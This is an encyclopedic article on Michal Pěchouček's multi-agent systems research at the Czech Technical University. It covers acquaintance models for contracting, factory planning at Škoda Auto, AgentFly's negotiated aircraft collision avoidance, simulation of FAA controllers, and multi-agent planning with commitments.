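# Michal Pěchouček's multi-agent systems research at the Czech Technical University's Agent Technology Center

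## What agents need to know about each other: factories and relief operations, 1998–2008

Michal Pěchouček (born 1972) is a Czech computer scientist who led a multi-agent systems research group at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). A multi-agent system is software in which many separate programs get work done by exchanging messages, with little or no central control. Pěchouček took an engineering degree in technical cybernetics at CTU in 1995, a master's degree in knowledge-based systems at the University of Edinburgh in 1996 and a CTU doctorate in artificial intelligence and biocybernetics in 1998. The group began inside CTU's Gerstner Laboratory, where openDemocracy lists him as head of the Agent Technology Division. By 2008 it was called the Agent Technology Center. Its early work examined how much information such programs need about each other and how much work it takes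 to keep that information current.

Pěchouček (2005) defines the basic terms in *Social Reasoning in Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, his lecture for the habilitation (a Central European qualification for senior university teachers). An agent is a program that chooses its own actions, reacts in time to changes around it, pursues a goal over a longer period and deals with other agents. Others can ask it to act but cannot force it to, a condition that Pěchouček (2009) spells out in *Planning autonomous actions in multi-agent environment*, his later lecture for a professorship. An agent usually has two parts, a body and a wrapper. The body does the agent's job, such as planning or searching a database, and often has no information about the outside world. The wrapper handles messages and collects information about other agents. An old factory program can therefore become the body of an agent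 if someone writes a wrapper for it.

The standard way for agents to share out work is the contract net, a protocol from 1980 in which one agent announces a task, others bid, and the best bid wins. It works well for a single task but gives worse results for a batch. It also has difficulty with jobs that can be split in many ways. Group member Vokřínek (2013) points out in *Contracting in Multi-Agent Systems* that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the amount of work, and the number of possible teams with the number of agents. No agent can call for bids on all of them, but one that already has a fair idea of what its partners can do may discard most of the splits without sending a message.

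### Social knowledge and its upkeep

Pěchouček uses the term "social knowledge" for what an agent believes about other agents. The 2005 lecture sorts it into four levels, numbered zero to three. The examples below use a hypothetical planning agent that deals with a milling workshop.

| Level | Content | Example | Usual upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address and message language | Where to send a request to the workshop | Central register |
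| 1 | Services | The workshop mills steel | Directory or middle agents |
| 2 | Changing properties: load, reliability, price | The workshop has no free time until Thursday | Each agent for itself |
| 3 | Intentions and preferences | The workshop will probably refuse small orders this month | Observation and inference |

Agents cannot interact without level 0. The levels above it are optional, and higher levels require more computation from the agent that holds them. Pěchouček presents this as a balance, because agents that know more send fewer messages, but agents that know everything about all the others spend their time reasoning about that knowledge.

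The lecture also has a formal definition. Write β_B(φ) for "the statement φ gives information about agent B" and Bel_A φ for "agent A believes φ". The social knowledge of A is then the set

sok_A = { φ : there is an agent B ≠ A with β_B(φ), φ is true, and A believes φ }.

The group's working systems store estimates, some of them wrong, so they do not meet the requirement that φ be true. Much of their design is for finding the errors.

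A central register is the easiest to build of the four ways to keep social knowledge up to date. It avoids duplicate records, but all traffic passes through it, so it may become a bottleneck in large or fast systems. Every practical system needs one to some extent, because new agents have to register somewhere. Middle agents offer the same service in a looser form. A broker finds the best recipient for a message, a matchmaker suggests partnerships that the parties can reuse later, and a mediator also coordinates the parties. Both arrangements suit facts that seldom change. If a directory also held prices and delivery dates, its agents would have to report every change, including the many that nobody asks about.

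Agents keep their own records of these quickly changing facts, either by asking each other at intervals (a pull model) or by subscribing to updates (a push model). Both methods require partners who are willing to share information. If they are not, an agent has to watch what they do and draw conclusions, which Pěchouček calls meta-reasoning.

### The tri-base model

An acquaintance model is the data structure in which an agent keeps its social knowledge. The group's own version, the tri-base acquaintance model or 3bA, appears in a paper by Mařík, Pěchouček and Štěpánková (2002), who designed it to hold down the explosion of messages between agents. It has three parts:

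- The co-operator base holds what rarely changes: partners' addresses, languages and responsibilities.
- The task base holds general knowledge of how to break a task into parts, together with ready-made, current plans for the tasks that others most often delegate to the agent.
- The state base holds each partner's present load and the progress of the tasks under way.

The agent first searches its task base for partners it might need and subscribes to them. Those partners report their load, capabilities, and estimates of cost and completion time, periodically or whenever something changes. The agent can revise its stored plans after each report. When an order arrives and time is short, it picks the best plan and delegates the parts without a round of bidding.

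3bA saves time when an agent makes a decision, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of messages. Vokřínek concedes that in the worst case total traffic is as heavy as before, and that mass subscription can cause a flood of messages. 3bA reduces traffic in communities that change slowly, where subscriptions generate no messages most of the time.

### Contracting with a rough estimate

A complete model of every partner would be wasteful, even if the partners agreed to supply it. A buyer dividing a delivery between two hauliers needs to know how long each would take to carry roughly the amount it will be given. The buyer has little use for the rest of the curve relating load to delivery time, but cannot tell which part matters before knowing the curve.

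In 2005 Pěchouček proposed a mechanism called iterative acquaintance models based contraction, or IAM ("contraction" here means contracting). The buyer starts with a crude estimate of what each supplier can do, computes the division of work that would be best if the estimate were right, and proposes it. A supplier that cannot deliver on those terms refuses. The buyer then corrects the part of the estimate that the proposal relied on and computes a new division, repeating the process until every supplier accepts.

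The 2005 lecture reports one test, in which two agents negotiated a delivery. IAM found the optimal duration and amount in 4 iterations, while uniform sampling, which spreads its queries evenly over the possible amounts, needed more than 20. The gap is large, but a single problem with two agents is thin evidence. Pěchouček also labels the underlying distribution "partially linear". According to Vokřínek, the later version of the method builds a partially linear model, so if IAM did the same, the test problem had the shape that the method handles best. Uniform sampling is also a weak baseline because it ignores earlier answers when choosing the next query.

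By 2008 the group was writing about an incrementally refined acquaintance model, IRAM. As in IAM, an agent uses an approximate model of its suppliers to propose a division of the task, then improves the model when they refuse, but the emphasis had shifted. IRAM starts with the simplest assumption, that one supplier takes the whole task, so the first round is an ordinary contract net. It adds detail only where refusals call for it. Its intended advantage is privacy as much as speed, because suppliers reveal only part of their costs and free capacity. Even this emphasis was not wholly new, since Pěchouček had lectured in Vienna in May 2005 on *The Use of Acquaintance Models for Efficient Contraction in Complex Competitive Environments*. IRAM looks like a later form of IAM rather than a separate invention.

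IRAM was mainly used to form virtual organisations, which are consortia of independent firms that answer a single customer's request. The firms sold, installed and maintained business software. They wanted larger contracts than any of them could handle alone, without sharing private business information with one another. In tests on several such cases, Pěchouček found that communication under IRAM fell over time, while a method that gathered full information first needed substantially more communication to find the best consortium. A European project called PANDA then deployed a prototype at real companies. Vokřínek counts about 38 partner agents at seven locations, 12 of them able to start a consortium, and up to 24.3 million possible consortia for an unrestricted request with five tasks. He calls the deployment successful but does not report how many contracts firms won through it.

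### Partners out of reach, partners unwilling to tell

Subscriptions stop working when the network fails, so the group designed stand-in agents for networks of mobile devices that drop in and out of contact. A stand-in is a partial copy of an agent, with the knowledge and procedures it needs to act on the original agent's behalf. The original sends it to a part of the network that may soon be cut off. Other agents there deal with the stand-in and can make plans that involve the absent agent. When contact returns, the stand-in and the original synchronise.

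The hard part is deciding where to put the stand-ins. In forward swarming, the owner predicts which places will both need its services and lose contact, and sends stand-ins only there. This keeps their number low but requires much advance knowledge about the network. Backward swarming needs no forecast, because stand-ins first spread to every relevant part of the network and those that go unused for a long time disappear. One version let stand-ins adapt their social role to the new situation, and another used small payments for information updates to judge which ones were worth keeping. Backward swarming is more robust and carries over more easily to new domains, but Pěchouček warns that it can create an enormous number of stand-ins in the community after the environment changes.

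Pěchouček, Rehák and Mařík (2005), in *Expectations and Deployment of Agent Technology in Manufacturing and Defence*, tested stand-ins in a simulation of relief logistics, measuring the share of requests for goods in a disaster area that the system met. With very poor connections, stand-ins did better than agents that only relayed messages. With reasonable connections, simple stand-ins were rather inefficient. Stand-ins that also synchronised with one another did well at every level of connection, and their lead was clearest when connections were of middling quality. However, the paper also notes that social knowledge alone gave the same results as stand-ins, which weakens the case for the more complex stand-ins, at least in this scenario. The remaining argument for them, made in the 2005 lecture, is that a stored record of a partner's load is shallow and cannot decide or negotiate for that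 partner during a long absence.

A partner may also be reachable but unwilling to share information. For this case the group had the meta-agent, an observer that takes no part in the system's ordinary work. It reads copies of the messages that other agents exchange, if they supply them, or else relies on what it can observe. Since no task passes through it, it cannot slow the others down. Its picture of the community has three parts: background rules that it takes as given, a growing list of observed events, and an "assumed model" of conclusions, which it revises as events come in. It can use these conclusions to influence the community, for instance by pointing out a bottleneck or an intruder.

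An observing agent reaches its conclusions by deduction or induction. Suppose there is a background rule that a transport agent with free trucks always accepts a request. If the agent refuses, a deductive observer can prove that it has no free trucks. An inductive observer may see the agent refuse several requests from one partner and guess that it will not work with that partner. The group compared deductive theorem proving with two inductive methods, version spaces and inductive logic programming, both of which generalise from examples. Inductive logic programming performed better overall, but it sometimes classified agents wrongly. Deduction never did, but this guarantee depends on the background rules always being true, which Pěchouček's set-up assumes.

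### Two factories in the car industry

The acquaintance models originated in production planning, where they were also tested most seriously. The group's planning system, ExPlanTech, used planning agents to break orders down and resource agents to represent machines, workshops and people. Its first customer was Modelárna Liaz, a Czech pattern shop that makes dies and moulds for carmakers, mostly as one-off projects. Twenty resource agents represented the shop's resources, including three five-axis milling machines and twelve designers. A typical project had five to ten production processes, most of which could be divided further, and the number of possible plans was well above 10¹⁰.

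The planner there had to split each project according to which resources were available, but their availability depended in turn on what the split required of them. It handled this with much the same loop as IAM. It made a straight-line estimate of each resource's availability, proposed a split, received a counterproposal from any resource that could not comply, and corrected the estimate. According to Pěchouček and colleagues, very few iterations brought the plan very close to the optimum. In *ExPlanTech*, Pěchouček, Vokřínek and colleagues (2004) mention daily use at an important Czech supplier to the car industry, a description that fits Modelárna Liaz.

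The second customer, Škoda Auto, was a much larger company, part of the Volkswagen group, and wanted a planner for its engine plant. The Gerstner Laboratory and CertiCon, a company where Pěchouček was a part-time consultant, designed the planner and built a prototype, and the software company Gedas wrote the final product. The plant had three linked assembly lines, two intermediate stores and a store for finished goods. Its daily output reached 2,000 engine heads, 2,000 three-cylinder "Rumpf" engines or 1,200 finished engines. Škoda asked for detailed plans covering six weeks that would keep stocks low and avoid both tool changes and needless handling of parts by workers.

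The planner works on two levels. At the top, a linear program (a standard method for finding the best values under constraints that are all straight-line relations) computes a rough plan for the six weeks. It leaves out whatever does not fit that form, such as late deliveries of material, slow starts to a shift and changes of tooling. The rough plan then goes to agents that represent the lines and stores, and these repair it in steps:

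1. Each agent tries to schedule its share of the plan and checks the result against those of the agents it depends on.
2. Where the plans clash, each agent works out the difference between the load the plan demands and its nominal load. This number is its priority for replanning.
3. The agent with the highest priority replans until its own constraints hold, and asks the agents that share resources with it for matching changes.
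4. Those agents replan in the same way and send back their revised plans. The exchange repeats until no constraint is broken.

Each agent uses a simple greedy method to order a day's work, since a more careful schedule would probably have to be redone after the next round of changes.

Pěchouček reports that scheduling 50 products on three machines over 28 days took less than one second on an ordinary PC. The figure comes directly after the description of the linear-programming solver, so it may well cover only the rough plan, not the agents' repairs. He acknowledges that nobody had proved that the agents could not get stuck undoing each other's changes, although practical experiments had raised no problem.

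He acknowledged in 2009 that a central planner could have done the job, and that the sponsor had originally expected one. Linear programming alone could not handle the nonlinear constraints, and randomised methods produced plans that users found hard to follow. According to the 2005 paper, a central algorithm would have been enough, but the main reason for using agents was an explicit request from Škoda, which wanted to simulate changes to the plant and then carry them out without much reprogramming. The two accounts are consistent if Škoda's wishes grew during the project, and the 2005 paper does describe an initial goal of a stand-alone planner, to which further requirements were added. Either way, agents were chosen for their flexibility, and the paper lists the hope that they can solve very complex planning problems among the common misunderstandings of the field.

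The 2005 paper describes both planners as "in routine use" at the factory, and the 2009 lecture reports that the components had passed full testing and entered the manufacturing process. *Agent-Based Approach to Mass-Oriented Production Planning* (Pechoucek, Rehak and colleagues, 2007) presents the engine plant as a demonstration that multi-agent concepts are applicable. All three accounts come from the developers. The 2005 and 2009 accounts are specific enough to make some real use likely, but neither gives a figure for lower stocks, a comparison with the previous way of planning or a statement from Škoda, so the benefit to the plant remains unknown.

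Few other factories adopted agents. *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006), a survey that Pěchouček co-wrote, found agents in use in only a few industrial sectors. Its nine case studies do not include Škoda, but they came from companies that collaborated on the survey, so the omission proves little. Pěchouček and Mařík (2008) concluded in *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies* that industry had not yet used the technology's full potential. Kadera, Jirkovský and Mařík (2021) still described adoption by industrial practitioners as low in *Revival of MAS Technologies in Industry*.

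### Relief coalitions and underwater mines

A factory's owner can, in principle, order every department to share its data, but relief organisations have no common owner, so they fit the theory better. With US Air Force funding, the group built a prototype that used acquaintance models to plan humanitarian operations. The prototype is based on a distinction between alliances and coalitions. An alliance is a long-term agreement to share some information about resources and to consider working together, while a coalition is a short-term team for one specific goal. *Role of acquaintance models in agent's private and semi-private knowledge disclosure* (Pechoucek and Marík, 2006) connects this distinction with the problem of confidentiality.

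An agent's knowledge is divided in a similar way. Its address is public, semi-private facts go only to selected partners, and it tells nobody other facts, such as its real costs. Partners in an alliance can thus form a coalition quickly from what they already know, without a general call for bids that would reveal their resources to outsiders. Vokřínek adds that the group applied the refined acquaintance model to get aid to people in need faster. This was a planning prototype, and the group's accounts don't mention any relief agency using it in an operation.

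The underwater minesweeping exercise, funded by the US Navy, combined acquaintance models, stand-ins and meta-agents in one scenario. A team of unmanned robots searches an area of seabed. When one finds a suspicious object, a human operator at the base needs to see a detailed picture or video, but the robots' acoustic modems carry less data the farther apart they are. The robots must therefore line up as a chain of relays. They organise the chain themselves because a central controller would be an obvious target for an enemy.

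The group wrote three algorithms for positioning the relay robots. In the first, the robot that found the object assigns every relay its position. In the second, the finder still chooses the relays, but each relay works out its own position. In the third, each robot recruits the next one along the chain. Pěchouček and colleagues thought this most decentralised version was justified only when the necessary information cannot reach a coordinator, as with partners who do not fully trust each other, and they noted that the mine search was not such a case. Their model assumed a flat sea bottom without obstacles and simplified the robots' movement. It also replaced the gradual loss of bandwidth with two fixed ranges, a short one for pictures and a longer one for coordination messages. To try the software on hardware, they replaced the simulated inputs with those of soccer-playing robots from the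 RoboCup competition.

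## AgentFly: from aircraft that negotiate to a simulation of US air traffic, 2004–2014

Air traffic offered a better case for fully decentralised control than the mine search. Airliners normally fly along fixed, pre-booked corridors while controllers on the ground keep them apart. Under free flight, which engineers were discussing by the late 1990s, each aircraft plans its own route and resolves conflicts with nearby aircraft. In *Decentralized Algorithms for Collision Avoidance in Airspace*, Šišlák, Samek and Pěchouček (2008) work with a version with no central element. Aircraft can communicate only within a limited range, and each has its own waypoints to reach at set times, so none has a full view of the traffic. The group had designed its agents for much the same conditions. From the mid-2000s, with US Air Force funding, it developed AgentFly to simulate free flight and compare ways of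 avoiding collisions.

### Aircraft as containers of agents

AgentFly runs on A-globe, the group's general agent platform, which carries messages between agents and can spread a simulation over several computers. According to the conference paper *Agentfly* (2011), the developers chose A-globe over alternatives such as JADE for its performance and scalability. They had also built A-globe themselves, so they were not neutral in choosing it.

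*AGENTFLY* (Šišlák, Volf and colleagues, 2008) describes each aircraft as a container that holds several agents and is responsible for its own flight. In a later version, a pilot agent plans the route and communicates with other aircraft, while a plane agent carries out the plan and simulates instruments such as radar and GPS. To fly in formation, aircraft agree on a meeting point, circle there until the last one arrives and negotiate their places, without a leader appointed in advance. Pěchouček argued in 2009 that the planning and avoidance agents could go directly onto real aircraft, since AgentFly needs no central component.

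### Finding a path, then fitting the speeds

Every flight starts from a plan that ignores other traffic. An aircraft cannot turn on the spot, so the planner builds the route from pieces that the aircraft can fly: straight lines, horizontal and vertical turns, and spirals for changing height in a tight space. The standard search method, A*, repeatedly extends the partial route with the smallest sum of length so far and estimated remaining distance. The length of each extension is difficult to choose because short steps produce huge numbers of candidate positions, while long steps miss narrow gaps between obstacles.

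Šišlák, Volf and Pěchouček (2009), in *Flight Trajectory Path Planning*, dealt with this by letting the step vary. Their Accelerated A* takes long steps in open air and short ones near obstacles. If l is the smallest permitted step and r is the radius of a sphere around the aircraft, then

step = 2ᵃ · l, where a is the largest whole number for which the nearest obstacle is at least 2ᵃ⁺¹ · l + r away.

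The aircraft therefore always has at least two steps of clear space around it, except close to obstacles, where the step cannot shrink any further. The planner estimates the remaining distance by computing the shortest flyable route to the goal as if there were no obstacles. The search ends once the best candidate's route to the goal is clear. The method needs no prepared map, which is useful because obstacles and no-fly zones may change before almost every search.

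In four flat test layouts with a wall, a half circle or narrow gaps, Accelerated A* was roughly 170 to 1,400 times faster than ordinary A* at the same precision, and its routes were less than half a percent longer. In the wall test it expanded 1,282 positions instead of 335,128. It was only 25 times faster in a maze, where the estimate did not help, and about five times faster in the only three-dimensional comparison. Šišlák and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in three dimensions to the coarse steps they had to use because ordinary A* ran out of memory with finer ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is still weakest for the case closest to real flight.

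A second phase assigns acceleration and deceleration to the straight parts of the path so that the aircraft reaches its waypoints on time. If the aircraft would have to fly below its minimum speed to avoid arriving early, the planner goes back and lengthens the path.

### Negotiation between two aircraft

Two flight plans collide if the distance between the aircraft is ever no greater than the larger of their two safety radii. To detect this early, each aircraft subscribes to the plans of all aircraft in radio range, much as the factory agents subscribed to each other's workloads. It receives only the next part of each plan, enough to detect a conflict without revealing the other aircraft's whole mission.

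The group's main way of resolving conflicts was iterative peer-to-peer collision avoidance (IPPCA). As Šišlák and colleagues define it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Each aircraft picks as its partner the one with which it would collide first. An aircraft that is already negotiating breaks off only for an earlier collision.
2. Both partners generate alternative plans from seven manoeuvres: turn left, turn right, climb, descend, speed up, slow down, or leave the plan as it is. They begin with the mildest form of each.
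3. Each partner gives its alternatives a utility between 0 and 1, which can combine route length, fuel and punctuality. It discards any plan that would cause a collision with a known aircraft at or before the time of the present one.
4. The partners exchange the near parts of the remaining plans, with their utilities, and combine them in pairs. They discard pairs in which they would still collide with each other by that time.
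5. If no pair is left, they add stronger manoeuvres and try again. Otherwise they adopt the pair with the highest sum of utilities.

As an invented example, suppose aircraft A and B are on crossing courses. If only A turns, the utilities are 0.90 for A and 1.00 for B, a sum of 1.90. If only B turns, they are 1.00 for A and 0.95 for B, a sum of 1.95. B therefore turns, because that gives the higher sum, although B would have been better off if A had turned.

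Aircraft with different owners might not accept a rule that adds up their interests like this. The alternative is for them to bargain, each proposing the outcome it prefers, until one gives way. The Zeuthen rule determines which one that is by comparing how much each has to lose:

risk of A = (A's utility from its own proposal − A's utility from B's proposal) ÷ A's utility from its own proposal.

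The risk counts as 1 if A's own proposal is worth nothing to A. The agent with the lower risk concedes. In the example, A's risk is (1.00 − 0.90) ÷ 1.00 = 0.10 and B's is (1.00 − 0.95) ÷ 1.00 = 0.05, so B concedes and turns, as before. The two rules can disagree, however, because the Zeuthen rule leads to the highest product of utilities, not the highest sum. For example, utilities of 0.72 and 0.75 spread the burden more evenly than utilities of 1.00 and 0.50, and have a higher product (0.54 against 0.50) but a lower sum (1.47 against 1.50). The 2008 demonstration paper describes IPPCA with the Zeuthen rule, but the group's published comparison from the same year used the sum.

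IPPCA allows a new pair of plans to create another conflict, as long as it comes later than the one just removed. Since aircraft always deal with their earliest collision first, the next collision keeps moving further into the future, and Šišlák and colleagues conclude that the process must end. Their argument covers only the aircraft that the two partners know about, and another aircraft coming into radio range can still introduce an earlier conflict.

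### Groups, fixed rules and silent aircraft

When aircraft negotiate in pairs, later negotiations cannot undo what earlier ones decided. So two aircraft hemmed in by others may have to make a long detour even if a small move by a neighbour would have let them through. The multi-party method (MPCA) allows such moves by searching combinations of manoeuvres for a whole group.

The group starts with the aircraft in conflict. A coordinator agent on one of them keeps a list of possible sets of flight plans and picks the one that has lost the least utility so far. If a plan in this set conflicts with an aircraft outside the group, the coordinator asks that aircraft to join. It then takes the earliest remaining collision, has the two aircraft generate manoeuvres, and adds the resulting sets to the list. The search ends when the set it picks has no collisions. In the worst case, the number of sets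 grows exponentially with the number of collisions, and Šišlák and colleagues expected the unlimited version to run out of time with hundreds of aircraft.

AgentFly also had a rule-based method, which served mainly as a baseline. Each aircraft classifies the conflict by the angle between the two courses and makes a fixed manoeuvre based on the FAA's visual flight rules, assuming the other will do the same. For aircraft that cannot or will not communicate, such as hostile ones or those with a broken radio, the planner predicts where they might go, treats those areas as moving no-fly zones and keeps replanning around them. A supervising layer on each aircraft chooses between the methods by comparing the time left before a collision with the time each method needs.

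### The comparison with up to 90 aircraft

Šišlák and colleagues compared IPPCA and MPCA in simulations with 5 to 90 aircraft, in steps of five, running each method 50 times at each number. The aircraft crossed a square airspace at a single altitude, on routes that forced many conflicts near the middle. Only route length counted towards utility. Both methods always ended with collision-free plans across the 85,500 simulated flights. Two further tests used difficult formations: a lone aircraft flying head-on towards a vertical wall of 13 others, and ten aircraft on a circle, each heading for the opposite side.

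| Measure | IPPCA | MPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance, random traffic | Baseline | 50–80% of baseline |
| Extra distance, wall of 13 | 2.843 units | 0.213 units |
| Extra distance, circle of ten | 1.963 units | 1.441 units |
| Total data sent, random traffic | Baseline | Almost the same |
| Peak bandwidth, random traffic | Baseline | Several times higher |
| Total computing time, random traffic | Baseline | Almost the same |

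In the wall test, IPPCA sent the lone aircraft all the way round the formation. With MPCA, the aircraft in the middle of the wall moved aside to open a small hole and then returned to its place.

Pěchouček and Šišlák nevertheless considered IPPCA the most suitable method for existing flight scenarios, because MPCA needed so much communication and computation. The 2008 figures support this for peak demand but not for total demand. MPCA does more work on each encounter but has fewer encounters to resolve, so its demand comes in bursts. These bursts matter more than the total when aircraft share a narrow radio channel just before a collision.

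### Simulated controllers for the FAA

By 2009 Pěchouček thought civilian air-traffic planning was the most promising use of AgentFly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was interested in testing it on heavily overloaded traffic nationwide. AgentFly would plan each flight separately, simulate all the flights together and resolve the conflicts. In its FAA work, the group then moved away from free flight and began to simulate the human controllers whose job free flight would have reduced.

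Controllers can handle a limited number of aircraft, and the FAA wanted to test new tools and procedures that might reduce their workload. In the most precise tests, real controllers manage simulated traffic. These tests run in real time and cover only a few sectors (the blocks of airspace that one controller position manages), but a small delay in one sector can spread across a region. Testing the whole country this way would need thousands of people.

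AgentFly's model of an air traffic controller is based on multiple resource theory, in which people have several separate pools of mental capacity. The model has four: visual, cognitive, auditory and psychomotor (physical actions such as typing). It breaks each duty, such as accepting an aircraft from the next sector, into short actions. Each action has a duration, a priority and a list of the resources it needs. Two actions can run at the same time if they use different resources. Otherwise the one with higher priority goes first.

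The simulated controller also has to work with incomplete information. It scans the radar screen region by region, so it may notice a change late. It predicts each flight from what it has seen, without access to the aircraft's plan. In a 2012 paper also titled *AGENTFLY*, Šišlák, Volf and colleagues add uncertainty about the aircraft's track, its height and the timing of its changes. Only one party can speak on the radio at a time, and an unacknowledged message has to be repeated. The FAA's Human Factors Laboratory supplied the values for durations and priorities.

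The simulation combines time steps with events. Aircraft and weather advance in equal steps, usually twelve seconds because US controllers' displays update that often. The actions of controllers and pilots are events with a time stamp and a priority, and a long action delays later ones. To cover the whole country, AgentFly divides the airspace among networked computers and shifts the boundaries as traffic moves. Šišlák (2014) reports in *Multi-agentní simulace letového provozu a jeho řízení* that this let AgentFly simulate a day of more than 50,000 flights in under an hour.

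Events also made runs exactly repeatable. Messages from several aircraft could arrive in an unpredictable order, so the same conflict might end differently each time. In his CTU bachelor's thesis, *Rozšíření iterativního párového algoritmu pro řešení kolizí*, Vrbský (2014) rebuilt IPPCA to remove this randomness. His improved version generated about two thirds as many flight plans on average, but the aircraft had to send each other more of them.

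### One hour in Sector 34, and the comparison with people

Šišlák, Volf and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of En-Route Human Air-Traffic Controller*, tested the model on an FAA scenario based on real data. They analysed one simulated hour, from 6:00 to 7:00 a.m., in Sector 34, the busier of the scenario's two main sectors. The number of aircraft moving between sectors and the controller agent's cognitive load both peaked between 6:15 and 6:30. The agent also failed to accept more incoming aircraft and left more conflicts unresolved in that period than in any other quarter of the hour. AgentFly removed such aircraft from the simulation, and removals also rose.

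The researchers concluded that the agents behave much like human controllers in the same situation and under the same load. The test could not establish this because it included no data from people handling the same traffic, a comparison the researchers planned for later. The agents could also resolve conflicts only by changing an aircraft's altitude, not by ordering a faster descent or a holding pattern, so some of their failures may come from missing options rather than overload. A model that postpones actions when its resources are busy will also make more mistakes as traffic grows.

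In 2013 TASC, an American company with expertise in air-traffic services, compared AgentFly with recordings of ten real controllers who had worked several sectors in busy 45-minute scenarios. The recordings covered radio calls, keyboard use and eye movements, and every two minutes the controllers pressed one of seven buttons to rate their workload. Šišlák reports a significant correlation between real and simulated workload in every scenario. Radio rates were fairly close, with the controllers making 3.12 outgoing calls a minute and receiving 3.78, while the agents made 3.63 and received 3.12.

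This is much better evidence than the 2012 test, though it supports a narrower claim than the researchers had made then. Šišlák's workload chart uses standardised scores, which show whether two curves rise and fall together but not whether the agents were as busy as the people. He also cites what he calls a perfect correlation in traffic complexity, but that measure depends largely on the number and movement of aircraft, and both simulations used the same traffic pattern. Even the radio figures differ in one respect, because the agents sent more calls than they received and the people did the reverse. TASC judged the model excellent at predicting workload and suitable as a faster substitute for human trials, especially in early research. *Validation of an Air-Traffic Controller behavioral model for fast time simulation* (Volf, Jakubův and colleagues, 2014) presented a validation of the same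 kind to the air-traffic community.

Šišlák wrote in 2014 that the FAA was using the model alongside its trials with people. He was AgentFly's chief architect, so this is the developers' account, but it is credible because the FAA helped set the model's parameters. In *NAS-wide simulation of air traffic with ATC behavior model*, Volf (2015) ran the controller model with increasing traffic to show how planners could use it for what-if studies of the whole US airspace.

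### Real aircraft and later use

Meanwhile, other members of the group tested the original idea of negotiating aircraft in flight. *Integration of Autonomous UAVs into Multi-agent Simulation* (Selecký and Meiser, 2012) describes two small fixed-wing unmanned aircraft fitted with on-board computers that ran a modified AgentFly. The move from simulation was less direct than Pěchouček had suggested. Wind made the planned turns impossible to follow, so the planner needed a new type of curve that drifts with the wind. Position errors required larger safety zones, and the clocks on the aircraft and on the ground had to be synchronized.

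Radio bandwidth was the most serious limit. Selecký and Meiser calculated that commercial modems with the necessary range could not carry the negotiation among even four aircraft flying towards the same point. This supports the group's earlier preference for the method with the lower peaks. In the one avoidance test they report, a real aircraft and a simulated one flew towards each other at 15 metres per second and resolved the conflict in less than ten seconds. They had not yet run a test with two real aircraft, but in 2013 the group demonstrated a follow-up project with two in a partly simulated environment.

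By 2009, the British defence company BAE Systems had used AgentFly as a testbed for its own research on probability-based collision avoidance. Volf's slides from 2015 list BAE Systems, NASA and the Swedish company Saab as industrial partners.

Most of the later documented work is on simulation. According to the Czech Technical University, AgentFly simulates more than 60,000 flights a day from runway to runway. In 2025, a spin-off company, AgentFly Technologies, launched a packaged version for airports and air-traffic services (CANSO, *AgentFly Technologies launches “AgentFly ATM Aircraft” simulation at Airspace World 2025*, 2025). This version estimates airspace capacity, fuel use, emissions and noise. The company's simulations still include models of how controllers think, according to *AgentFly Technologies*, a profile by the Czech state investment agency CzechInvest. *Airspace World 2026*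 (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026) describes a newer tool for planning drone traffic over cities, which also estimates how the public will perceive the routes and landing areas.

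## Planning with partners and against opponents, 2006–2022

AgentFly dealt with one planning problem, how to keep aircraft flying separate routes from colliding. In his 2009 professorial lecture, Pěchouček looked for lessons that would apply to other groups of agents. He defined multi-agent planning as several agents each making plans that they must fit together because they share either a goal or scarce resources. He left aside the related problems of how a central planner directs many actors and how several computers split the work of calculating a single plan.

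### Five phases and their gaps

The only general scheme Pěchouček found came from the computer scientist Edmund Durfee, who in 1999 divided distributed planning into five phases:

1. Task decomposition: one agent, as a rule, splits the shared goal into tasks.
2. Subtask delegation: the tasks go to agents that seem to have the right skills.
3. Conflict detection: each agent compares its task with its real abilities, its plans and its earlier commitments.
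4. Individual planning: each agent works out how to do its own task.
5. Plan merging: the agents adjust their plans so that they do not clash over space or other resources.

Pěchouček's main objection is to the first phase, because in a relief operation run by several organisations there may be no agent that can do the whole job or knows how to divide it.

He also doubts that the phases are separate. If the agent in charge knows exactly what its partners can do, splitting the task before allocating the parts is inefficient, and a single algorithm should do both. If it knows only their addresses, it has to negotiate, and the partners will turn down unsuitable tasks during the negotiation, so a later search for conflicts would find little. According to Pěchouček, separate phases make sense only where the quality of this knowledge differs between situations or teams.

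Durfee's scheme also lacks a phase in which agents monitor a plan and repair it. Pěchouček recommends local repair. The affected agent first replans its own task, then a small group reallocates tasks, and the agents divide the goal again only if that fails. The repaired plan may be worse than a completely new one, but it is ready sooner, which matters in air traffic. Loss of contact mainly affects delegation and merging, the two phases that depend most on communication. The scheme does not deal with opponents, which does not surprise Pěchouček because Durfee designed it for cooperation.

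Pěchouček proposes four kinds of component, which designers link loosely to suit each application rather than in a fixed sequence. A conventional planner searches for a course of action, using information about other agents that negotiation supplies and acquaintance models store. Social commitments record what each agent has promised to do. Against opponents, the designer replaces the planner with one that anticipates hostile moves, and adds strategic bargaining and models of the opponent.

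The lecture supports this proposal with three case studies but no formal proof. Air traffic is the strongest case, because the aircraft have private goals and no common task to decompose or delegate. The consortia of software firms also fit well, because the firms guard their business data. The Škoda Auto planner is a poor example, and Pěchouček concedes that the factory did not present the difficulties on his list. He also complains that the field lacks abstract architectures with proven properties, but his own proposal does not provide one. A designer can use it to identify which methods to consider, but not to determine what any combination of them guarantees.

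### Commitments with a way out

Of the four components, social commitments do most to protect a plan against change. Pěchouček takes the formal definition from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge:

(Commit A ψ φ λ), where λ = {(ρ₁, γ₁), …, (ρₖ, γₖ)}.

Agent A promises to bring about the goal φ once the condition ψ holds. The set λ lists the permitted ways to drop that goal. If A comes to believe ρ₁, it may drop φ, but it must then bring about γ₁. The commitment does not specify how A should reach the goal, so A can change its methods without consulting anyone.

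In an invented example, a haulier promises to deliver flour to a bakery by noon once the mill has loaded the truck. Loading is ψ and delivery is φ. If the truck breaks down, the haulier can drop the original commitment by delegation, but must find another haulier to make the delivery. If the road is closed, the haulier can drop it by relaxation, but must negotiate a later time with the bakery. The weakest kind of commitment requires only that the agent tell its partners it is giving up.

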